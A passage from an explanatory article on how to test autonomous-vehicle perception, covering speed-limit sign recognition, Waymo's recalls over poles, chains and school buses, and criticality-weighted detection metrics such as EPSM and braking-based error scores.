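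The requirements apply only to undamaged, uncovered signs in weather free of fog, heavy rain and snow. Real signs are often in worse condition. Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025), in *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, used lidar to estimate how well 462 signs in Columbia, Missouri, reflect headlights. Their system flagged 68 (15%) for immediate replacement. This is an automated estimate from one American city, but it suggests that a night test using only good signs leaves out a common problem.

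Measuring accuracy by distance can also hide errors. If a car passes 20 speed limit changes in 100 km and gets five of them wrong for 1 km each, it has the correct limit for 95% of the distance but gets only 75% of the changes right.

In June 2026, Thatcham Research published results showing a similar gap in three production cars. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, an MG ZS had the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, just above the EU threshold, but for only 74.3% of the limit changes. A BMW i5 scored 98.4% and 90.3% on the same measures. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, such as 100 mph.

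Thatcham wants regulators to count speed-limit changes as well as distance. Neither measure is enough alone. Counting changes gives an error that lasts 50 m the same weight as one that lasts 20 km, and both measures ignore the size of the error, so reading 30 as 80 counts the same as reading 80 as 70.

The EU rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) are written for cars with a driver in charge. The European Commission describes ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and says that it should not need the abilities of a self-driving car. Passing the ISA tests is therefore weak evidence that a driverless car would obey speed limits.

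### Limits that apply only at certain times

The EU tests largely leave out the fourth task. An ISA system may ignore conditions such as the time of day, the weather or whether the car is towing a trailer, and assume the most common case. Euro NCAP's (2025) test protocol for trucks aims to encourage recognition of more conditional limits than the law requires.

This matters for self-driving cars in school zones, for example. In the United States, a lower speed limit near a school often applies only at set hours, while a light flashes, or when children are present. Similarly, a school bus's stop arm applies only while it is extended.

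In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency's summary of the case, lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes or injuries. On October 9, NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. The agency has not found a defect.

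Even if the allegation is correct, the software might have failed at any of the four tasks, by missing the sign, misreading the number, applying it to the wrong road or failing to recognise that the limit was active. It might also have done all four correctly and still driven the car faster than the limit. A video of a speeding car can't show which of these happened, but a record of the limit that the software had identified as in force could rule out several of them.

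A useful test would send the car past the same school-zone speed limit sign several times, with the light flashing and with it off, inside and outside school hours. If the test ran only while the limit was active, software that always drove at the lower speed would pass. That would be safer than ignoring the limit, but it would not show that the software detects when the limit applies.

### What maps can and can't supply

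Many self-driving cars carry detailed maps, so a developer could argue that reading signs from images matters less than these tests imply. A map can store the position of a stop sign, the lane it governs and the hours of a school zone, and it still works when fog, graffiti or a parked ambulance obscures the sign. The maps in the Waymo Open Dataset include stop signs, and the European Commission considers a combination of cameras, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps the most reliable approach to intelligent speed assistance.

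Maps work best for permanent signs. Roadworks can introduce a new limit overnight, while the EU rules require map updates for ISA only once a year. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that a car's estimate of its position may be slightly off, so it may look for a sign in the wrong place. A map can record that a limit applies when a light flashes, but the car still needs a camera or a live signal to detect whether the light is flashing.

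The software also needs a rule for when the map and the camera disagree. Under the EU regulation, the real numerical sign overrides the map, which is right at roadworks but lets a false reading replace a correct map limit. If the map took precedence, it would prevent that error, but the car could miss a temporary limit at roadworks. A developer could compromise by using the lower of the two limits, though the car would sometimes slow down unnecessarily.

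Maps also make test results harder to interpret. A car that stops at a mapped junction may have detected the stop sign, or it may have relied on the map. Testers can distinguish the two by covering a permanent stop sign on one run and, on another, putting up a temporary one that is not on the map. A car that stops at the covered sign but not at the temporary one is relying on its map.

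## Waymo's recalls over poles, chains and school buses

When a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, traffic on an undivided road has to stop in both directions. Once the arm folds back, the bus is an ordinary vehicle again. This changeable condition is the object's state, which is distinct from its class. Gates and traffic lights also have states.

Waymo recalled its robotaxi software in 2024, after a car hit a utility pole, and in May 2025, over collisions with chains and gates. In December 2025, it recalled the software of 3,067 robotaxis because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on too early. None of these recalls took cars off the road. In each case, Waymo updated the affected cars before reporting the defect to NHTSA.

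| Recall | Vehicles | Known events | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision, no injuries | New software and map |
| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | New software |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations, no collisions | New software |

The rising number of vehicles mostly reflects a growing fleet, since each recall covers every driverless car that had the affected software.

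Self-driving software can mishandle an object because its class list omits the object, because it recognises the object but gives it too little weight, or because it gets the object's state wrong. Adding classes to a test would expose only the first kind of failure.

### A pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. It was travelling at 8 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the report sent to the agency. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

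1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

The system had therefore detected the pole but seems to have given it too little weight. Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. Cars need such an estimate because braking hard for a plastic bag or a tuft of grass can itself cause a crash. Waymo also doesn't say which class the software assigned to the pole, so a wrong label may have caused the low score.

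Waymo changed how its software responds to poles and added hard road edges to the map. The map change protects a car even if the software still gives a pole the wrong damage score, but only where the map is complete. Waymo made both changes at once, so avoiding the pole now doesn't show that a car's perception has improved.

The combination of conditions also helps explain how testing could have missed the fault. If each condition held independently in one of every 20 encounters with a pole, all four would coincide once in 160,000 encounters. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on a safety blog, similarly says the car could probably have driven straight down the alley without trouble. But the post questions how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Engineers could have caught the low score without staging the pullover, by listing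 the software's damage scores for solid objects and looking for implausibly low ones.

### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA asked the company about seven of these collisions, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded.

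That wording covers almost every possible cause. The sensors may have missed a chain, or the software may have discarded the few points on it as noise. The software may also have detected the chain but treated it as something the car could drive through, or braked too late.

A chain is hard for lidar to detect. If a sensor's beams are 0.2° apart vertically, they are about 10 cm apart at 30 m, so a level chain 2 cm thick can lie entirely between two of them. A sagging chain would cross some beams but still return only a few points.

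Class lists often leave out chains as well. The 23 nuScenes classes include barriers and debris but no chains. Waymo's public dataset has only four classes and also omits chains, but the software in its cars may use many more classes, so the omission doesn't show that the cars lacked a suitable one. For gates, the state may matter more than the class, because software that recognises every gate but takes a closed one for open will still hit it.

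Waymo said a software release dated November 7, 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. Waymo had installed it across the fleet by December 26. The last known collision happened on December 11, during the rollout, and Waymo did not say which version that car was using. The collisions were rare relative to the amount of driving. By the time of the recall, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, according to Carrier Management (2025).

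### Cars that stopped for the bus and then drove on

The school bus recall differs from the pole and chain recalls because the cars generally responded to the bus at first. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the signals ended.

Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between two aims. Its cars are supposed to wait for a stopped school bus, but also to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. If a waiting car's software estimated that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, the car would drive on to clear the way.

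The feature for priority vehicles predated the problem, which Waymo reported appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025. That release reached much of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted.

By this account, the software classified the bus correctly and seems to have identified its state correctly too. The correct label may have contributed to the error, because the software had to recognise the bus as a priority vehicle before it could try to get out of its way. The software gave the flashing lights too little weight relative to getting out of the way. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17 that prioritised staying stopped over clearing the way.

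This software would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped. Testers need to keep the signals on for as long as a real bus might, with other traffic moving around the bus, and check that the car waits until the last child has crossed. They should also repeat the test with the signals off, as with the flashing light in a school zone.

Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and said its sensors could still detect people while a car passed a bus. That detection lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a bus can hide a child until the child steps into the car's path.

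### The question sent to a remote agent

People may have caused at least one of the later incidents. When Waymo's software has low confidence in its interpretation of a scene, it can request help from a remote assistance agent, who gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, about two months after Waymo finished installing the fix.

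An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction in clear daylight. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out, and the car was the first vehicle to stop. The software then sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

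The question combined the object's class and state, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. Two separate questions would have shown which part the agent got wrong. The NTSB has not published what images the agent saw, how long they had to answer, or the software's confidence level before it sent the question.

It is also unclear whether the software should have accepted the answer. Suppose that wrongly passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly waiting behind an inactive one. The car should then proceed only if the probability p that the signals are active satisfies

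1,000 × p < 1 − p

which means p below about 0.1%. If the software starts at 50% and the agent is right 98% of the time, a "No" lowers p only to 2%. That is still 20 times too high, so the car should wait or ask someone else. The numbers are invented, but they show why a fairly reliable person may not be reliable enough to overrule a possible stop signal.

The case does not show that remote staff caused the other incidents. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised wider concerns about how self-driving companies use remote operators. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also asked what evidence of repeated violations should lead a company to suspend service, a question more about management than perception.

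### Whether the school bus fix worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier fix was adequate, and it can lead to another recall. NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software update. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

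Without the total or the dates, it is unclear from "a majority" whether the problem became more or less frequent. Suppose NHTSA counted 20 incidents in the two months before the fix was complete and 30 in the ten months after. A majority would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. A fair comparison would also need to account for how often Waymo's cars met a bus with active signals, since the fleet grew and schools closed for the summer.

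The Austin school district's counts are more informative, although they cover only one city:

- By November 20, 2025, the district had documented 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*.
- By mid-January 2026, the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

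The five violations after the November 5 letter are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it. The five added between November 20 and mid-January are stronger evidence, if they happened in that period and the district didn't find them later in older recordings. That is about 0.6 a week, or roughly one a week if only five of the eight weeks were school weeks. The rate may have fallen, but the violations didn't stop.

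News reports in November 2026 still gave a figure of 19 cases for Austin. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds six in Atlanta, and reports that in one Austin case a car stopped briefly, then proceeded while a student was crossing. The same figure of 19 appears in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email that NHTSA's Topka (2025) sent to Waymo in November 2025, so it probably leaves out the later cases.

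Waymo responded to the query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The absence of citations is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and decide to issue a ticket. The first known event, in September 2025, didn't result in one. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

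Waymo had refused Austin's request to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off. At the time of the recall, it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The later incidents could have happened because the original fault remained, remote agents gave wrong answers, or the software sometimes failed to recognise the signals. NHTSA has not published findings that would distinguish between these causes.

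### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A longer class list can never include everything that might lie in a road. The main technical reply is to detect obstacles without naming them. One method, occupancy prediction, estimates which parts of the space around the car contain something solid:

1. The software divides the space into small cubes, or voxels.
2. A neural network uses camera or lidar data to estimate the probability that each voxel is occupied.
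3. The planning software avoids paths through voxels whose probability exceeds a threshold.

A fallen tree, a sofa and a pole can all block the path, whether or not the training data had a class for them. Many occupancy networks predict both whether each voxel is occupied and what class it belongs to, but the planner can use the occupancy prediction alone.

The threshold matters because a path passes through many voxels. If each of 100 empty voxels has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%, and a car that braked for any such voxel would hardly move. Raising the threshold or requiring several neighbouring voxels to exceed it prevents many false alarms, but makes thin objects easier to miss. A chain 1 cm thick fills about 0.05% of a voxel 40 cm wide. Developers usually build the training labels from lidar points, so if the lidar missed the chain, the network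 may learn to mark that space as free.

Anomaly detection instead looks for parts of an image that fit none of the known classes. A simple version uses the network's highest class probability at each pixel x:

a(x) = 1 − max p(c | x)

If the network assigns a deer's pixels probabilities of 35% for person, 33% for bicycle and 32% for vegetation, the anomaly score is 0.65. But a classifier limited to a fixed set of classes may assign "person" a probability of 95% for an animal absent from its training data, which gives an anomaly score of only 0.05.

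In *RbA*, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) avoid this by scoring each class separately. They count a pixel as an anomaly if its scores for all the known classes are low. They tested the method on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark from 2021 whose unusual objects lie outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. One test set has 100 images with such objects anywhere in the scene, and the other has 327 images with obstacles on the road ahead.

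The table compares RbA with the simple version. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones.

| Test set and measure | Simple version | RbA |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual objects, AP | 28 | 94 |
| Unusual objects, false alarm rate | 72% | 4.6% |
| Road obstacles, AP | 16 | 95 |
| Road obstacles, false alarm rate | 17% | 0.08% |

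These large improvements show that a network can find many objects outside its class list. Part of the gain comes from training on more street scenes and on images with unrelated objects pasted in. The remaining false alarms still matter, because a 4.6% rate means 46,000 wrongly flagged pixels in an image with a million ordinary ones. On the road, the rate is far lower, at 400 pixels in 500,000, or the area of a 20-by-20 square.

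Large objects dominate these scores, as in other pixel-based measures, so the benchmark also includes separate measures for whole objects.

### Rules, movement and weight

Detecting obstacles without classifying them would have helped in only some of Waymo's cases. It might have revealed a chain that no class covered, but it would have helped little with the pole, which the system had already detected, unless the planner had treated every solid object as something to avoid.

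Occupancy would not have helped with the Austin bus, because the bus was on the other side of the road and the space in front of the Waymo was free. The law required the car to stop for a school bus with active signals, and that requirement can't be inferred from the shape of the bus. A network that missed buses in darkened images, as DeepLabV3+ did, could still use occupancy to avoid hitting one, but not to determine when to wait for the children.

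The movements of unnamed obstacles are also harder to predict. A deer and a road sign may each occupy a few voxels beside the road, but only the deer can jump in front of the car. If an unnamed object is already moving, software can track it and extend its path, which would have improved on Uber's practice of treating "other" objects as stationary. If an animal is standing still, the software has to recognise it as an animal, or at least as something that can move by itself, to leave extra room.

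Some hazards are not solid objects, and occupancy software could treat the flat surface of a flooded lane as ordinary road. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Here too, the defect was in the vehicles' response rather than their detection.

In July 2026, Waymo issued another recall because its cars could enter motorway construction zones at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars prioritising other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The space between two rows of cones is clear of obstacles, so to recognise the zone a car must understand what the cones and signs mean together. As with the chains, the wording does not make clear whether perception or planning failed.

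A practical system can use occupancy to avoid solid objects of any kind, and use object classes and states to apply traffic rules and predict movement. Testers need to check each part separately, because a car that avoids hitting school buses may still pass them illegally.

### Low crash rates and a rare failure

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human driving in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The data ended in January 2025, almost eight months before the first known event in the school bus recall, so they don't measure how the recalled software performed.

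Waymo's later crash figures could still look good, because illegally passing a school bus doesn't affect the crash rate unless the car hits someone. The rate does include a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car braked and the child reported only minor injuries. Even a collision beside a school bus would barely change the average. If human drivers injured 100 pedestrians and Waymo's cars injured 8 over the same distance, a ninth injury would reduce Waymo's advantage from 92% to 91%.

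The failures are also rare compared with the distance driven. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations in the recall fell within about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involved no school bus, so this rate is a poor measure of how often a car failed when it met one.

Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, the company told Education Week (2026). If they encountered 3,000 a week and illegally passed two of them, they would follow the law 99.93% of the time but still commit about 70 violations in a 36-week school year. Five times as many cars with the same failure rate would commit about 350.

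Waymo has claimed that its updated cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, which could be true even if the fix was incomplete. In the Austin case, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But a software fault can repeat across thousands of cars on the same day, unlike one driver's carelessness. Average safety figures that cover many software versions can also hide a new fault in the latest one.

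The lack of collisions is weak evidence that passing a bus is safe. Austin's 19 early violations and Atlanta's six led to no reported collisions. Even if these 25 events were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a collision would extend to almost 14%. The true risk is probably far lower, since the cars can still detect and brake for people. A more useful measure would be the share of encounters with active school bus signals in which a car fails to wait. It would be published for each software release, with the remote agents' answers recorded separately.

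## Scoring objects by the danger they pose

Criticality metrics weight each object by the danger it poses in its scene, regardless of its class. Testers estimate that danger from the object's position, speed and path. A truck stopped in the car's lane can therefore count for more than a pedestrian walking away behind the car. These metrics penalize errors less when the car is unlikely to hit the object, whereas hierarchical AP penalizes some errors less because the classes are related.

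Testers compute these scores after a drive, from recorded or simulated data in which they know where every object really was.

### Most missed pedestrians are far away

Brüggemann and colleagues ran a segmentation network on 50 synthetic street images containing 893 pedestrians. They then sorted the pedestrians by whether a car travelling at up to 50 km/h could reach them while braking. Each zone in the table includes the smaller ones.

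| Zone ahead of the car | Pedestrians | Completely missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 893 | 244 (27%) |
| Up to 50 m | 305 | 15 (5%) |
| Up to 25 m | 95 | 1 (1%) |
| Up to 12.5 m | 32 | 1 (3%) |

The overall miss rate of 27% therefore greatly overstates the immediate danger. But the figures depend on what counts as a miss. If the network's prediction has to overlap a pedestrian by more than 50%, misses within 50 m rise from 15 to 125.

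### One missed cyclist and a score of zero

Sorting by zone ignores how objects move and how badly a collision would hurt someone. Volk and colleagues, who wrote their metric in 2020, include both:

1. They predict the positions of the car and every real object for slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop.
2. They mark an undetected object as safety-critical if it comes too close. The minimum distances come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for safe driving.
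3. They estimate the speed of impact and give the collision a score of 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries or 0 for probable death. Collisions with vulnerable road users get lower scores.
4. They multiply the detector's ordinary quality score by the lowest collision score in the frame.

In simplified form, the safety score for detection is

S = f_c × f_t × (MODA + MODP) / 2

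Here f_c is the lowest collision score, and f_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the system takes longer to detect objects. MODA is 1 minus the ratio of total misses and false alarms to real objects, and MODP is the average IoU of the detected objects.

In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. But it missed a cyclist whom the car would probably have killed, so its safety score was 0. Volk and colleagues had increased the speeds in the recording to produce a collision, so the scene shows how the scoring works rather than a danger in the original drive. The score is also crude, because missing a second cyclist would not lower it further.

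On a larger set of KITTI recordings, Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). Volk and colleagues take this as a sign that Faster-RCNN missed dangerous objects or located them badly, but they don't count such errors, and a gap of 0.02 is too small to show which detector is safer.

### EPSM and a truck in the lane

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, simplified this approach. They give each object a criticality C, for how likely it is to matter, and a severity I, for how bad a collision would be. Both run from 0 to 1. For an object on a collision course, criticality depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

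C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This formula gives a criticality of 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and the object gets the highest of these scores. A pedestrian within about 5 or 6 m of the car gets a criticality of 1 whichever way they are walking, because they can turn abruptly.

The weight of a missed object is w = C × I. The score for the whole scene is

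S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where c is each object's criticality. The worst miss has to come first for the factor of 16 to serve its stated purpose, although the paper describes the opposite order. A detected object must have a weight of 0, since perfect detection gives a score of 1.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h. A truck has stopped 28 m ahead, an oncoming truck will pass 3.5 m to the side, and two pedestrians are walking away 20 m behind. The stopped truck is two seconds away, so its criticality is 0.82. The near-miss formula gives the oncoming truck 0.95 because it will pass so close. If the pedestrians' criticality is 0 and hitting the stopped truck has a severity of 0.6, two detectors without false alarms compare as follows.

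| | Criticality | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck stopped ahead | 0.82 | Missed | Found |
| Oncoming truck | 0.95 | Found | Found |
| Two pedestrians behind | 0 | Found | Missed |
| **mAP** | | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **EPSM object score** | | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Detector A has an AP of 0.5 for trucks and 1 for pedestrians, and detector B has 1 and 0. A's safety score is

1 − (16 × 0.49) / (16 × 0.82 + 4 × 0.95) = 0.54

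Detector A wins on mAP, and by even more if the tester looks only at pedestrians, but it would drive into the truck.

However, if the oncoming truck were absent, the stopped truck's criticality would cancel out of the formula and A would score 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It would score the same if the stopped truck were four seconds away instead of two, even though there would be twice as much time to detect it.

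### EPSM on simulated crashes

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from 159 crash scenarios in DeepAccident, a simulated dataset. They generated detections with a statistical model that misses more objects at greater distances, rather than running a real detector. The average F1 score was 0.974. The average object safety score was 0.697, and the lowest was 0.019.

The two scores have different scales, so the gap between their averages doesn't show that F1 is misleading. Better evidence comes from a scene in which the simulated detector repeatedly missed a vehicle approaching from the left. As the vehicle came closer, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that F1 can be high even when a detector misses a dangerous object, but not how often that happens with real detectors. Gamerdinger and colleagues found that the two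 kinds of score agreed in most scenarios.

EPSM also scores how well the system detects lanes, and combines the two results so that the worse one counts more. It leaves traffic sign recognition to future work, so a system that missed every stop sign could still get a perfect score. It also drops the tracking part of the 2020 metric, so label changes like those before the Tempe crash would affect the score only if they led to a missed detection.

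### How hard the car would have to brake

EPSM's object score has no term for false alarms, which can make a car brake dangerously for nothing. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure both kinds of error by the braking they would demand. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

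a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance to the object and t a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For a miss, they also account for the object's acceleration and take the highest value of a while the object remains undetected. They call this the maximum deceleration rate (MDR) and treat 4 m/s² or more as critical. A car approaching a stopped truck at 50 km/h would need 4.0 m/s² if it detected the truck at 28 m, and 8.9 m/s² if it did so only at 15 m.

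Kaul and colleagues score a false alarm by its false speed reduction (FSR), which is the average deceleration it would require multiplied by its duration. In one nuScenes recording, a nonexistent object was detected ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It would never have required more than gentle braking, but the FSR reached 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). FSR can exceed the speed a car could lose. The highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s, because the recorded car never responds to the false alarm and the required speed reduction keeps accumulating.

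A third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. Avoiding one missed car ahead required the maximum braking of 10 m/s² but only about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Steering would be easier than braking if the next lane were free, but the measure doesn't check whether it is.

The table shows the results for cars on nuScenes. A car that goes undetected for many consecutive frames counts as one miss.

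| System | Misses | Critical misses | False alarms | Total FSR, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint raised more false alarms than AB3DMOT, but its false alarms would have caused a third less unnecessary braking. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, did best on false alarms and worst on critical misses. This may be partly because Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence cut-off for all three systems. Across the two datasets they tested, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for criticality.

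The number of critical misses Kaul and colleagues count depends heavily on how they predict paths. Before scoring an object, they check whether it and the self-driving car could collide within five seconds if either accelerated, braked or swerved moderately. This check ignores lanes, and about 90% of the cars counted as critical misses on nuScenes were not in the self-driving car's path. A stricter check, which gives each vehicle a single predicted path, reduced the critical misses for cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47 across the three systems, but it can exclude a vehicle that later turns into the self-driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their metrics for finding errors worth inspecting, not for certifying that a system is safe. They tested only cars and trucks, not pedestrians.

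### Sorting the errors of 44 pedestrian detectors

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure of danger in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They trained four detector designs 11 times each on CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for the Cityscapes images, and sorted the errors of the 44 detectors into categories.

Clearly visible pedestrians that the detector misses are classed as foreground if they are at least 190 pixels high and as background if they are smaller. Three more categories cover missed pedestrians hidden by objects, by other people or by both. False alarms can be boxes of the wrong size, boxes slightly out of place, or "ghost detections" unrelated to any pedestrian. Feifel and colleagues consider ghosts the most disruptive, since a second box around a real person does little harm.

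The next table gives the miss rate in percent, averaged over nine permitted levels of false alarms. The standard test covers pedestrians at least 50 pixels high and at least 65% visible. In the last column, only ghosts count as false alarms.

| Design | Standard test | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
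| FPN-ResNet | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

BGC-HRNet came first in every column, but FPN-ResNet rose from last to second and MDLA-UP fell from second to last. The standard test mostly measures how well a detector finds distant people, because the images contain 1,269 background pedestrians and only 348 in the foreground. MDLA-UP's fall is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training, since its 95% confidence interval in the last column (2.5 to 3.1) doesn't overlap CSP-ResNet's (1.9 to 2.4). The intervals don't account for the possibility that a different set of 348 foreground pedestrians would have changed the order.

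Feifel and colleagues also looked for a confidence cut-off at which a detector misses nobody in the foreground. With a very low cut-off, 37 of the 44 detectors achieved this and the other seven missed one person each. None of the seven was an MDLA-UP detector, although that design had the worst average in the last column. The average includes many cut-offs that a cautious developer would never use. However, lowering the cut-off produces more ghosts. Even the best detector produced about one for every two images at the setting that minimised its foreground misses.

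### Assumptions about braking and injury

The main objection to all these metrics is that they replace a choice of classes with assumptions about braking, paths and injuries. Kaul and colleagues' two collision checks show how much the assumed paths matter, and assumptions about braking can matter just as much.

Feifel and colleagues chose 190 pixels because a person 1.7 m tall appears that high at 22 m, their estimate of the stopping distance from 30 km/h on a slippery road. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives about 45 m, so many pedestrians counted as background would be within the stopping distance. A child 1.15 m tall reaches 190 pixels only at about 15 m, so the same child 20 m away counts as background, even though a car travelling at 30 km/h could not stop in time under the same assumptions.

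Brüggemann and colleagues' smallest zone rests on the opposite kind of assumption, that a car can stop from 50 km/h within 12.5 m. This requires a deceleration of 7.7 m/s² from the first instant, with no reaction time. Uber's test car in Tempe could not brake that hard automatically.

For injuries to pedestrians, EPSM uses a formula fitted to real crashes. The probability of death is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A))

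where V is the car's speed, apparently in km/h, and A is the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h this gives 3% for a 30-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old. Driving datasets rarely record age in years, so a tester usually has to assume one. The verbal grades are also a matter of judgement. In 2020, Volk and colleagues called a safety score of 0.5 "good", while EPSM calls the same score "bad".

Ordinary AP isn't neutral either, since it gives a pedestrian behind the car the same weight as one in front. The assumptions in criticality metrics are at least explicit numbers, so a tester can change the speed, road surface or predicted paths and rank the detectors again. If one detector ranks first under all plausible settings, that result is much more credible than a ranking from a single setting.

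### Why pedestrians needed their own metric

An object's class matters even in metrics meant to score danger regardless of class. Most criticality formulas come from encounters between vehicles, which can't suddenly move sideways as pedestrians can. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well such formulas identify the critical pedestrians in DeepAccident.

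| Metric | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Time to accident | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| RSS distances | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| New metric for vulnerable road users | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Precision here is the share of pedestrians flagged by a metric who are labeled critical, and recall is the share of pedestrians labeled critical whom the metric flags. Time to collision flags almost no pedestrians because it requires the paths of the car and the pedestrian to meet, while time to accident flags almost all of them.

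The new metric assumes that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at 2.8 m/s but is more likely to walk forwards. It flags the pedestrian if the area they could reach overlaps the area the car could reach. It also flags anyone on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance. The metric performs better than the older ones but still misses more than half of the critical pedestrians. The published F1 is 0.57, but the published precision and recall would give 0.61.

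No crash record says which pedestrians were critical, so the researchers had to create the labels by rule. They used two methods:

- **Agreement between metrics:** an object is critical if time to collision, RSS and a third metric, which also considers crash severity, all flag it.
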